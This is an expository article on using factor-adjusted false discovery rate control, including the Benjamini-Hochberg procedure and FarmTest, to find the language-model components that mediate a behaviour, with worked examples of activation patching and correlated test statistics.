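# Factor-adjusted false discovery rate control for finding the model components that mediate a behaviour

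## Searching a network for mediators and counting false discoveries

Factor-adjusted false discovery rate control is a family of statistical methods for testing many hypotheses at once when a few hidden common causes make many measurements rise and fall together. The analyst estimates those causes, subtracts their contribution, and then chooses which hypotheses to report so that, on average, only a small share of those reported are false.

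Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it, face a similar problem. To find which parts of a language model mediate a behaviour, they test hundreds or thousands of parts whose activity is correlated, and some of the parts they report may play no role in it.

### Components, exposure and the indirect effect

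A language model takes a text (the prompt) and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It then converts the logits into probabilities. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called the multilayer perceptron (MLP).

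Here, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can measure and alter separately. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the usual choices, from single neurons and attention heads to whole layers. It also covers directions in activation space that don't align with any single neuron. Finding these directions requires training an extra module, such as a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. The choice of component determines how many tests are needed. GPT-2 small (2019) has 144 attention heads, while a search over neurons in a large recent model can cover tens of thousands of candidates in each layer.

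Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought mediation analysis from medicine and the social sciences to language models. Their analogy is a drug that causes headaches. Some patients take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin also affects their health, so part of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug and is called the exposure. A component that carries part of the change's effect on the output corresponds to the aspirin and is called a mediator. For example, after the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Replacing "nurse" with "man", the exposure in this example, changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%.

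Vig and colleagues measured the output as a ratio of the two probabilities. Much later work uses the logarithm of that ratio, which equals the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other and is called the logit difference, or margin. On this scale the nurse prompt scores about −2.0 and the man prompt about 2.6, so the exposure moves the output by roughly 4.6. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most, because components contribute to logits roughly additively. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. They also warn that the difference rises equally whether the right answer's logit increases or the wrong answer's logit decreases, so an intervention that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions can look like it restored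 the behaviour. Correcting for multiple testing cannot remove this kind of false positive, because the measured effect is real and only its interpretation is wrong.

To define the indirect effect, write M(x) for the activation that a component takes on prompt x, and Y(x, m) for the output when the prompt is x and the researcher forces the component to the value m. Let x be the original prompt and x′ the changed one. Then:

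- total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))
- direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))
- indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

For the indirect effect the prompt still mentions the nurse, but one component receives the value it would have had if the prompt had mentioned the man. (Mueller and colleagues subtract in the other order, so signs differ between papers.)

A component therefore mediates a behaviour only if the exposure changes the component and the component changes the output. In the simplest linear case, the exposure shifts the activation by a and each unit of activation shifts the output by b, so the indirect effect is the product ab, which is zero if either a or b is zero. A neuron that responds strongly to "man" is not a mediator if nothing downstream uses its activation, because then b = 0. A head that pushes the output towards "he" whatever the subject of the sentence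 is not a mediator either, because a = 0.

A doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but a researcher can, as Vig and colleagues point out, rerun the same prompt through a network under any intervention. The indirect effect for a single prompt is therefore an exact number. But the effect differs between prompts, and a claim about a behaviour covers a whole population of them, so it requires statistics. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the prompts they gave to a leading method for finding circuits (connected sets of components that together produce a behaviour), and the method often returned substantially different circuits.

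### Ablation, patching and attribution

Ablation is the bluntest way to alter a component. The researcher overwrites the component's activation with zero, or with its average over a set of prompts, and observes how the output changes. But activations carry many kinds of information. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation picks up a component that matters for any of these. It also tests only the second link, from component to output, because the replacement value does not depend on the exposure.

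Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with one component overwritten by its saved value, and records how far the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" move. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a component that responds to English or to statements of fact in general should show no effect. Patching between contrasting prompts measures the indirect effect defined above, as *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) also explains. The result can depend on the direction of the patch, so a finding of "no effect" applies only to the particular intervention used. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, copying the correct activation of one into a run on the wrong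 prompt restores the answer, but corrupting one in a run on the right prompt changes nothing, because the other still produces it.

Exact patching needs one run of the model for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching needs much less computation. It estimates the effect of patching a component by multiplying the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each activation, by the difference between the two activations. One backward pass yields the estimates for all components. The method is a straight-line approximation, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of its error to the curvature of the network downstream of the component. They propose also computing the next term of the expansion. When that term is as large as the estimate, the estimate may be wrong in size or even in sign. The size of the error depends on the model.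 In π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.089 between attribution patching and exact patching, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The activation table and the effect table

A search of this kind produces two tables. The activation table has one row per prompt and one column per component, and each cell holds a measured activation. A head's output is a list of numbers, often 64 or 128 of them, so the researcher first has to reduce it to one, for instance by projecting it onto a chosen direction. With invented numbers:

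| Prompt | Head A | Head B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| The man said that | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| The nurse slept because | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| The man slept because | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The effect table has the same layout, but each cell holds the change in the output when the researcher alters that component on that prompt. Here the alteration gives the component its value from the matching "man" prompt, and the output is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she":

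| Prompt | Head A | Head B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The nurse slept because | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Head A responds to the exposure and changes the output. Head B hardly responds to the exposure, so patching it has almost no effect on the output, although ablating it might still change the output a good deal. Neuron C responds clearly to the exposure but does not affect the output.

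One run of the model fills a whole row of the activation table, but exact values in the effect table take one run per cell. Attribution patching can fill the effect table with estimates instead, but their errors are systematic. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared estimated and exact effects cell by cell. On a single prompt, the errors of many components shared one sign. Across prompts of the same task, a given component's error tended to have the same sign. Averaging over more prompts does not remove such a repeated error, so a significance test on that component's column tests whether its average estimate differs from zero, not whether its average effect does. In the paper's experiments on factual completion, a correction learned from a limited set of exact measurements cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79%.

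### From effects to a list of components

Each column of the effect table corresponds to one component. The component's p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as the observed data if the component has no average effect over the population of prompts. A researcher who reports every component with a p-value below 0.05 will wrongly report about one in twenty of the components with no average effect. That is tolerable for a single test. But if 20 of 1,000 components are mediators and the search finds all 20, it will also report about 49 of the other 980, and about 70% of the reported components will be wrong.

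Many searches compute no p-values. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) count a head as detected when its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. If the effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were just normally distributed noise, six or seven heads would still pass. In their main test, the model has to complete sentences such as "John gave a book to" with the right name. The heads detected there all belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers had traced by hand, and the rule's bigger failure was missing other heads in the circuit. Still, the rule ranks components against one another and does not guarantee any error rate.

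Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced the guarantee that most statisticians now use in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. Suppose that a study reports R components and that V of them are false. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, or zero if the study reports nothing. The researcher doesn't know V, so the FDP of a particular study is unknown. No procedure can keep the FDP low every time, because if no component mediates the behaviour, a single reported component makes it 100%. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected FDP over repetitions of the study. For a network, a repetition means a fresh sample of prompts.

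The older Bonferroni correction is stricter. It divides the permitted error level by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false report. That suits a conclusion that a single mistake would ruin. A search that only draws up candidates for closer study can tolerate a few mistakes, and the strict threshold Bonferroni uses to avoid them also excludes real mediators.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with i × q/m, where q is the FDR the researcher will accept. It finds the largest i whose p-value falls at or below its threshold, and reports that component and all those with smaller p-values. Here it is for ten components at q = 0.05:

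| Rank i | p-value | Threshold i × 0.05/10 | At or below threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.046 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.050 | no |

An uncorrected cut-off of 0.05 reports seven components. Bonferroni, with its single threshold of 0.005, reports two. Benjamini-Hochberg reports four.

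With its sliding threshold, the procedure picks the largest p-value cut-off that keeps the estimated share of false reports within q. If the researcher reports everything with a p-value up to t, the expected number of false reports is at most m × t, and dividing this by the number of reports gives a rough upper estimate of the false share. With t = 0.019 the estimate is 10 × 0.019/4, or 4.75%. With t = 0.046 it is 10 × 0.046/7, or 6.6%, which is above q.

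FDR control limits the average FDP over repeated studies. This study reports four components, so its own FDP can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If one such study in five had exactly one false component and the others had none, the FDR would be 5%.

Interpretability researchers have begun to use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, screened the attention heads of three small Pythia models for those that help a model infer a rule from examples, then tested the 20 to 30 shortlisted heads in each setting on separate prompts. Between 12 and 23 passed at q = 0.10. The separate prompts matter because the procedure assumes that the researcher fixed the hypotheses in advance. Many circuit searches refine their hypotheses as they go, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead in that situation.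 *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, still lists multiple testing for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions that statisticians could make.

### Why the columns move together

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for the case where the test statistics of the components without an effect are independent of each other. A transformer's architecture makes dependence between test statistics very likely.

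All components of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, which is a list of numbers at each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this list as the sum of the numerical code of the token at that position and the outputs of all earlier layers. A component reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and writes to it by adding its own output, which all later components can read.

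Components that read from the same stream tend to have correlated inputs. Let x be the stream's content at some position, a d-dimensional vector that varies from prompt to prompt with covariance matrix Σ. A neuron with reading direction r receives the input r·x. The covariance between the inputs of neurons j and k is then rⱼᵀΣrₖ, which is zero only if the two directions are orthogonal with respect to Σ. This cannot hold for every pair, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and at most d varying linear readings of a d-dimensional vector can be mutually uncorrelated. Each neuron then applies a non-linear function to its input, which may weaken the correlations but need not remove them. The running sum also leaves out the rescaling of the stream before each reading, a simplification that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes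 too. Since all the components that read at a position share that rescaling, it adds to their shared variation.

Measurements show that attention heads depend on one another. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) covers three models of 7 to 10 billion parameters, with about 30,000 token positions for each, and finds that linear combinations of a few other heads' activations accurately approximate a head's activations. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) finds that recovering more than 99% of the model's performance takes about 39% of the dimensions of attention outputs, but more than 95% of the dimensions of MLP outputs. It attributes part of this to overlap between the subspaces of different heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) finds related structure in the weights. It compares the directions in which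 each head writes with those in which later heads read, and finds that alignment is far from chance in 70% to 89% of head pairs, well above it in some and well below it in others.

All of this evidence concerns activations and weights, so the case for the effect table is more of an inference. Every effect is measured on the same logit difference, so a prompt on which that difference is easily changed will probably show larger effects in many columns at once. If the table is filled by attribution patching, the same-signed errors that Zhang and colleagues found would also add a common shift to each row.

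If a hidden variable such as the topic or length of the prompt moves hundreds of columns together, one unlucky sample of prompts can push many idle components past the threshold in the same study. Statisticians address this with factor adjustment, which estimates the hidden variables, called latent factors, from the table itself and removes their effects before testing. They extended the method to mediation in 2026.

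It is unclear whether factor adjustment would keep spurious components off the list when the data come from inside a network. Nobody has verified that the factor model holds there, and the shared variation may itself be part of the mechanism the researcher is looking for. No published study appears to have applied factor-adjusted mediation testing to network activations, so the answer has to come from the methods' assumptions and from experiments on related problems.

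## How shared factors distort false discovery counts, and how to remove them

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 idle components, meaning components with no average effect on the output. For each one, the researcher computes a z-score by dividing the mean of its column in the effect table by the standard error of that mean. These z-scores follow a standard normal distribution. If the researcher reports every component with a z-score above 2.5 or below −2.5, each has a 1.24% chance of being reported, so about 12 are reported on average.

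If the z-scores are independent, the number that pass stays near this average. In most studies it lies between 5 and 20. Now let half the variance of every z-score come from one shared factor:

zⱼ = √0.5 × W + √0.5 × eⱼ

Here W is the value of the shared factor, drawn once per study, and eⱼ is noise private to component j. Both are standard normal. Each z-score taken alone has the same distribution as before, but any two of them now have a correlation of 0.5. The average number that pass is still 12. The number to expect in a particular study depends on W:

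| Value of W in the study | Idle components expected to pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 3 | 296 |

When W is 0, a component passes only if its private noise exceeds 3.54 in absolute value. When W is 2, the factor adds 1.41 to every z-score, so private noise of 1.54 is enough. W lies between −0.67 and 0.67 in half of all studies, and for any W in that range, about two idle components or fewer pass on average. W is above 2 or below −2 in only about one study in 22, but those studies produce roughly half of all false reports.

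The researcher cannot tell from the length of the list which kind of study this is. Suppose there are also 40 real mediators with effects strong enough to pass at any value of the factor. When W is 0, the list has about 40 components, and about 1% of them are false. When W is 2, it has about 102, and 61% are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg estimate of the false share falls from 32% to 13% even though the actual share rises, because the extra false reports increase the estimate's denominator, the number of components on the list.

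Some methods also estimate how many components are idle, which can add further error. Storey's q-value method counts the p-values above a level such as 0.5, where real effects rarely fall, and scales the count up. In the original example with no mediators and W at 2, only about 146 of the 1,000 idle components have p-values above 0.5. Doubling this gives an estimate of 292, as if the other 708 had real effects. This may be part of the reason that Kim and van de Wiel (2008), in *Effects of dependence in high-dimensional multiple testing problems*, found that the q-value method did not adequately control the FDR in simulated tests with randomly generated correlation matrices.

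### When the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee still holds

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR when correlated statistics meet a condition they call positive regression dependency. Roughly, a higher statistic for one idle component must never make high statistics elsewhere less likely. For normally distributed statistics tested in one direction, the condition holds if no idle component is negatively correlated with any other component.

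A search inside a network will probably not satisfy this condition. A component can raise or lower the logit difference, so researchers usually test for effects in both directions. Kluger and Owen (2021) note in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion* that the condition fails for two-sided tests of correlated statistics. They also note that simulations have found the FDR below its nominal level in more general settings, so the lack of a proof may matter little in practice.

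Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a correction that works under any dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 tests, so controlling the FDR at 5% means running the procedure at 0.67%. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this correction as often too conservative, with a substantial loss of power (the share of real effects that a method finds).

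All these results concern the FDR, which is an average, so individual studies can still have a very high proportion of false discoveries when it is controlled. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which all m hypotheses are true nulls and all m p-values are identical. Positive regression dependency holds, and the FDR equals q exactly. With q at 5%, 95 studies in 100 make no discoveries and the other five falsely reject all m hypotheses.

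How much the FDP varies depends largely on how far the correlations reach. If each component is correlated with only a few others, which statisticians call weak dependence, chance errors largely cancel out over thousands of tests and the FDP stays near its average. *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion for Dependent t-Tests* (2022) notes that the FDP's variance still differs from what independent tests would give. Errors caused by a factor that reaches every component do not cancel out in the same way, because in any one study they all point the same way or in directions set by the loadings.

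### The FDP for a given value of the factor

Kluger and Owen's theorem describes the FDP of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when the statistics share latent factors. They hold the factors at the values they took in one study and let the number of tests m grow. Under regularity conditions the FDP then approaches

q × F₀(τ)/τ

where τ is the p-value cut-off on which the procedure settles, and F₀(τ) is the fraction of all tests that are idle components with p-values below τ. Random deviations from this limit shrink in proportion to 1/√m.

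Without a shared factor, a fraction τ of the idle components have p-values below τ, so the limit of the FDP is q times the proportion of idle components, which is never more than q. With a shared factor, that fraction can be much larger or smaller than τ. Testing more components then doesn't help, because it only brings the FDP closer to a limit that may be far above q.

The formula can be applied to a variant of the earlier example. Take 1,000 components, of which 900 are idle and 100 have z-scores centred on 2. Keep the correlation of 0.5, test in one direction only, and set q at 10%. The approximate results are:

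| Value of W | Components reported | False reports | FDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | almost none | not meaningful |
| 1 | 70 | 6 | 9% |
| 2 | 366 | 267 | 73% |

The tests are one-sided and the correlations are positive, so Benjamini and Yekutieli's theorem applies, and the FDR averaged over all values of W is at most 9%. But a researcher whose study happens to have W = 2 still reports 267 idle components.

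Kluger and Owen found the same pattern with more realistic correlations. They fitted a three-factor model to the activity of 22,283 genes in 37 people, 23 of whom had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and simulated tests with the resulting correlations. At q = 0.1 the FDR stayed below 0.1, but the FDP had a long tail of high values. Dividing all the correlations by ten shrank the tail to a level they no longer found alarming. Strong correlations confined to separate blocks of 100 tests did little harm. They also drew 1,000 sets of factor values and ran 1,000 simulations with each. The variance of the FDP between sets was about 325 times the average variance within a set, so nearly all the variation came from the factors.

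For a network, this suggests that correlations among a few heads in one layer matter less than variation that reaches components throughout the model. The residual stream could supply such model-wide variation.

When real effects are rare, bursts of false reports are also larger relative to the number of true ones. Kluger and Owen prove that if the number of real effects grows more slowly than √m, the FDP approaches 100% for every factor value at which the procedure keeps reporting a fixed share of all tests. A search for a few dozen mediators among tens of thousands of neurons is close to this case.

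### The approximate factor model

If the analyst knew W, the repair would be simple: subtract its contribution from every z-score. One z-score per component is not enough to learn both W and how strongly each component responds to it. But behind each z-score there is a whole column of measurements, and the columns show which components move together from prompt to prompt. The usual model is

Xᵢ = μ + B fᵢ + εᵢ

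Xᵢ is row i of the table, with one entry for each of the p components. In an effect table, μ holds the true average effects, which the researcher wants to test. The vector fᵢ holds the values of K latent factors on prompt i, and each row bⱼ of the matrix B holds the loadings of one component. The vector εᵢ holds the idiosyncratic parts.

The factors have mean zero over the population of prompts, so they do not bias a column's mean in the long run. In a sample of n prompts, however, their average f̄ is not exactly zero, and the mean of column j is

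X̄ⱼ = μⱼ + bⱼ·f̄ + ε̄ⱼ

The mean of every column with a non-zero loading is therefore off by a multiple of the same f̄. In the one-factor example, W is f̄ divided by its standard error. Collecting more prompts makes f̄ smaller, but the standard errors of the column means shrink at the same rate, so the z-scores remain just as correlated.

Estimating f̄ requires three assumptions. There must be few factors compared with the number of columns. Each factor must be pervasive, meaning that it affects a substantial share of the columns. The idiosyncratic parts must be uncorrelated in a strict factor model, or at most weakly correlated in an approximate one. If a factor also varies with the exposure, subtracting it can remove part of the effect of interest.

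Pervasive factors are visible in the covariance matrix of the columns. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, this matrix is

Σ = BBᵀ + Σ_ε

where Σ_ε is the covariance matrix of the idiosyncratic parts. In the one-factor example with 1,000 components, the correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 500.5 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.5. The eigenvector that belongs to the large one gives the loadings, up to a scale. A factor that moves only a handful of columns produces no such gap and is hard to find, although by Kluger and Owen's results it also does less damage.

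Theorists usually assume that the factors' eigenvalues grow in proportion to p. *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (2015) shows that slower growth can be enough to estimate the FDP consistently, as long as it is faster than √p.

The loadings and factors are not unique. For example, doubling every loading and halving the factor gives the same product. This doesn't matter here, because the analyst subtracts only the product.

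### From surrogate variables to principal factors

Geneticists met this problem before interpretability researchers did, because a single unrecorded difference between samples can shift the measured expression of thousands of genes. Leek and Storey's surrogate variable analysis was an early solution. *SVAw*, a paper on a web tool for the method, describes it in four steps. The analyst first removes the signal of the variable under study and looks for shared patterns in what remains. The analyst then finds the genes that drive each pattern, builds a surrogate variable for each pattern from those genes, and includes the surrogate variables as covariates in the regression for every gene.

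In *A factor model approach to multiple testing under dependence*, Friguet, Kloareg and Causeur (2009) described the shared variation with a strict factor model. They used it to reduce the variance of the error rates and proposed a conditional estimate of the FDR. Their tests missed markedly fewer real effects than the classical ones. In *Factor Analysis for Multiple Testing (FAMT)*, Causeur, Friguet and colleagues (2011) turned the method into software for gene expression studies.

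In 2012, Fan, Han and Gu introduced principal factor approximation, which starts from the test statistics instead of the raw data. It assumes that the statistics are normally distributed with a known covariance matrix, which can take any form. *Enhancing Signal Proportion Estimation Through Leveraging Arbitrary Covariance Structures* (2025) describes the method as splitting this matrix into eigenvectors and treating the leading ones as factors. The paper warns that the remainder varies less, but the correlations within it can still take any form. Fan and Han later extended the method to covariance matrices estimated from data, if the estimate is precise enough.

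Fan and Han's version uses the factors only to estimate the FDP and leaves the test statistics unchanged. In the example with 40 mediators and W at 2, a researcher using it could learn that about 62 of the 102 reports are false. But the reports would still be in their old order, and the researcher wouldn't know which ones to drop.

### FarmTest step by step

*FarmTest* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2017), short for factor-adjusted robust multiple testing, adjusts the statistic of every component. The procedure takes a table with n rows and p columns, a number of factors K and a target α for the FDP, and runs as follows.

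1. Estimate the covariance matrix of the columns in a way that limits the influence of extreme values. One version works with differences between pairs of rows, so that the unknown means cancel, and caps the contribution of large differences.
2. Take the K leading eigenvectors and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The entries are the estimated loadings b̂ⱼ.
3. Regress the p column means on the loadings, using a robust loss. The resulting coefficients f̂ estimate f̄, the average of the factors in this sample.
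4. Compute the adjusted statistic Tⱼ = √n × (μ̂ⱼ − b̂ⱼ·f̂)/σ̂ⱼ for each component, where μ̂ⱼ is a robust estimate of the column's mean and σ̂ⱼ is the estimated standard deviation of its idiosyncratic part.
5. Let R(z) be the number of components whose statistic is at least z in size. Find the smallest z for which 2p × Φ(−z)/R(z) is at most α, and report those components. Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z.

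Unusually, the regression in step 3 uses components rather than prompts as its data points. There are hundreds or thousands of components and only a few factors, so the regression has plenty of data even when there are few prompts.

Step 5 estimates the false share in the same way as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. That estimate failed in the opening example because the number of false reports varied widely with W. Removing the factors makes the statistics of idle components nearly independent, so the number of false reports in a given study should be close to its expected value. FarmTest is therefore designed to control the FDP of the study at hand, which is more useful to a researcher than controlling the average FDP across studies. The estimate is slightly too high because it counts all p components as idle. Fan and colleagues suggest combining it with Storey's estimate of the idle share,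 which is safer to use after the adjustment than before.

Subtracting the factors also removes noise. If a factor accounts for half the variance of a column, removing it multiplies the z-score of a real effect by √2, so a mediator at 2.0 moves to about 2.8. Factor adjustment can therefore add weak mediators to the list as well as remove idle components.

### One adjustment by hand

Here are five components with one latent factor and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no idiosyncratic noise:

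| Component | Loading | Column mean | Loading × 0.3 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Dividing the mean by the loading gives 0.3 for A, B and C, and 0.925 for E. D has no loading, so it carries no information about the factor. If the factor averaged 0.3 in this sample, it fully explains the means of A, B, C and D and leaves an effect of 0.50 in E.

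Ordinary least squares would give an estimate of 0.44 instead of 0.3, because it penalises the square of each residual and the large residual of E pulls the estimate up. The subtraction then leaves an effect of only 0.39 in E, a real mediator, and creates spurious negative effects of −0.14 in A and B and −0.07 in C.

FarmTest uses the Huber loss instead. For a residual u and a chosen limit γ, this loss is u²/2 when |u| ≤ γ and γ|u| − γ²/2 otherwise. Because the loss grows only linearly beyond γ, a larger residual has no more influence on the estimate than one of size γ. With γ = 0.01, the estimate in this example is 0.304. In the regression of step 3, real effects are the outliers, and the Huber loss keeps them from distorting the estimated factor.

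Fan and colleagues use the same loss to estimate the means and covariances, but they use it because many kinds of data contain more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. In a table with thousands of columns, a few are likely to contain a huge value by chance, and that single value can shift a column's ordinary average enough to make the column a discovery. The cap biases the estimated mean of a skewed column, so they let it rise with the number of rows, in proportion to √(n/log(np)), and choose the constant by cross-validation.

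The five column means could also have arisen if the factor's average was zero and the real effects in A, B, C and E were 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.74. The means alone don't rule this out. FarmTest gives the first explanation because it assumes that most components are idle.

### Tests on simulated and real data

In their main simulations, Fan and colleagues generated tables with 500 columns and 100 to 200 rows. Twenty-five columns had a true mean of 0.5, and the rest had a true mean of zero. Three latent factors linked the columns. The idiosyncratic noise was either normal or came from one of three distributions with more extreme values or a skew. They repeated each setting 1,000 times.

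With 100 rows, independent normal factors and a p-value cut-off of 0.01, the methods found these shares of the 25 real effects:

| Noise | FarmTest | Factor adjustment without robust loss | Principal factor approximation | No adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.3% | 87.2% | 86.3% | 58.5% |
| t with 3 degrees of freedom | 81.6% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 44.2% |
| Gamma | 81.6% | 65.8% | 63.9% | 28.1% |
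| Log-normal | 79.8% | 56.6% | 53.4% | 24.2% |

(The FarmTest column is for the version that estimates each entry of the covariance matrix with the Huber loss. The version with pairs of rows did about as well.)

Under normal noise, removing the factors accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the robust loss reduced it by about two percentage points. Under the other distributions, both contributed. At a target of 5%, all the methods that adjusted for the factors kept the average FDP near or below the target when the noise was normal. With heavier tails, only the two versions of FarmTest did. Testing without adjustment controlled the FDP worst under every distribution.

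The FDP estimates were less impressive. Even for FarmTest, the typical relative error was about 70% to 80% with 100 rows, so for a true FDP of 10% the estimate was typically off by seven or eight percentage points. Without adjustment, the typical error was between 179% and 330%. Chance explains some of this error, since only about five of the 475 idle columns pass a cut-off of 0.01 in each run, and such small counts vary a lot. Even so, an estimated FDP of 5% from a single study is only a rough guide to the true value.

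Fan, Li and Liao (2020), in *Recent Developments on Factor Models and its Applications in Econometric Learning*, ran a simpler simulation that shows how the FDP varies across runs. They simulated data with one factor, 200 rows and 1,000 columns, a quarter of which had real effects, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%. With factor adjustment, the FDPs from the 1,000 runs clustered around the target. Without adjustment, the FDPs had a higher mean, a larger variance and a long tail.

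The data in all these simulations came from a factor model, so the results show that the adjustment works when its assumptions hold, but not whether any particular table satisfies them.

In real data, removing shared factors can still leave a good deal of dependence. Fan and colleagues applied FarmTest to gene activity at 10,707 probe sites in 246 children with neuroblastoma, a cancer, and compared the 56 patients in one outcome group with the 190 in the other. Four factors explained 42.6% of the variance in the smaller group and 33.3% in the larger. Among the first 100 genes, removing these factors cut the number of strong correlations (above 1/3 in absolute value) from 1,452 to 666 in the smaller group and from 848 to 414 in the larger.

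At a level of 1%, the two versions of FarmTest reported 3,912 and 3,855 sites, with 3,762 in common. Adjusting for factors without the robust loss gave 3,509 sites, and not adjusting gave 3,236. A more powerful method would be expected to produce longer lists, but nobody knows which sites truly differ between the groups, so the comparison cannot show that the extra reports are correct.

### When real effects are common

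The theory behind FarmTest requires the number of real effects to grow more slowly than √p, where p is the number of components tested. As a rough guide, √p is about 32 for 1,000 components and 100 for 10,000. If the neuroblastoma lists are even approximately right, more than a third of the sites have real effects, which is far more than the theory allows.

Du and Wu (2020), in *A factor-adjusted multiple testing of general alternatives*, explain how factor adjustment goes wrong when many effects are non-zero. Their application is finance, where a column is a stock and a real effect is a mispriced stock. They cite an estimate that about 37% of assets in the US market are mispriced. Non-zero effects enter the regression that estimates the factor. If they are unrelated to the loadings, their influence largely cancels out, which probably explains why Fan, Li and Liao's simulation succeeded with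 real effects in a quarter of the columns. If components with high loadings also tend to have large effects, the regression attributes part of those effects to the factor, and subtracting the factor removes that part.

Du and Wu first run unadjusted tests, set aside every column that passes, and estimate the factor from the rest. They then retest all the columns with the adjusted statistics, set aside any others that pass, and repeat until no new columns pass. Setting aside some idle columns by mistake in the first step does little harm, as long as the unadjusted tests detect the real effects and enough columns remain for the regression.

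Du and Wu compared factor-adjusted methods on simulated returns modelled on 1,634 Chinese stocks, with a target FDR of 10%. When 10% of the stocks had real effects unrelated to the loadings, all the methods performed close to an ideal procedure that is given the factor. When 20% had such effects, an earlier method failed to control the FDR. When the effects were also related to the loadings, Du and Wu's one-step version became biased as well, and the iterative version stayed closest to the ideal.

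Zheng and colleagues question whether modelling the dependence is necessary. They prove that an analyst who knew the actual distribution of the idle components' statistics in the study could keep the FDP at or below its target, whatever the dependence. In the opening example with W at 2, the idle z-scores centre on 1.41 with a standard deviation of 0.71. A z-score of 2.5 is only about 1.5 standard deviations above that centre, so it is not unusual for an idle component.

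The analyst has to estimate this distribution. In 2004, Efron proposed doing this from the bulk of the statistics. Zheng and colleagues split the data to obtain at least three statistics for each hypothesis, and use the agreement between them to separate idle components from real effects. They report that methods which model the dependence may fail to control the FDP when every pair of statistics has the same strong correlation, as in the opening example, but that their own method remained reliable. Equal correlations can cause trouble for Du and Wu's method, for example, because its regression first subtracts the average loading from every loading. If all the loadings are equal, this leaves only zeros, and the regression cannot estimate the factor.

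However, using an estimated null distribution changes only the cut-off, not the ranking of the components. When the loadings differ, a non-mediating component with a high loading can rank above a weak mediator with a low one, and no cut-off can separate the two correctly. Subtracting the factor's contribution to each component's score can reverse their order.

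## When the latent factor is also a confounder

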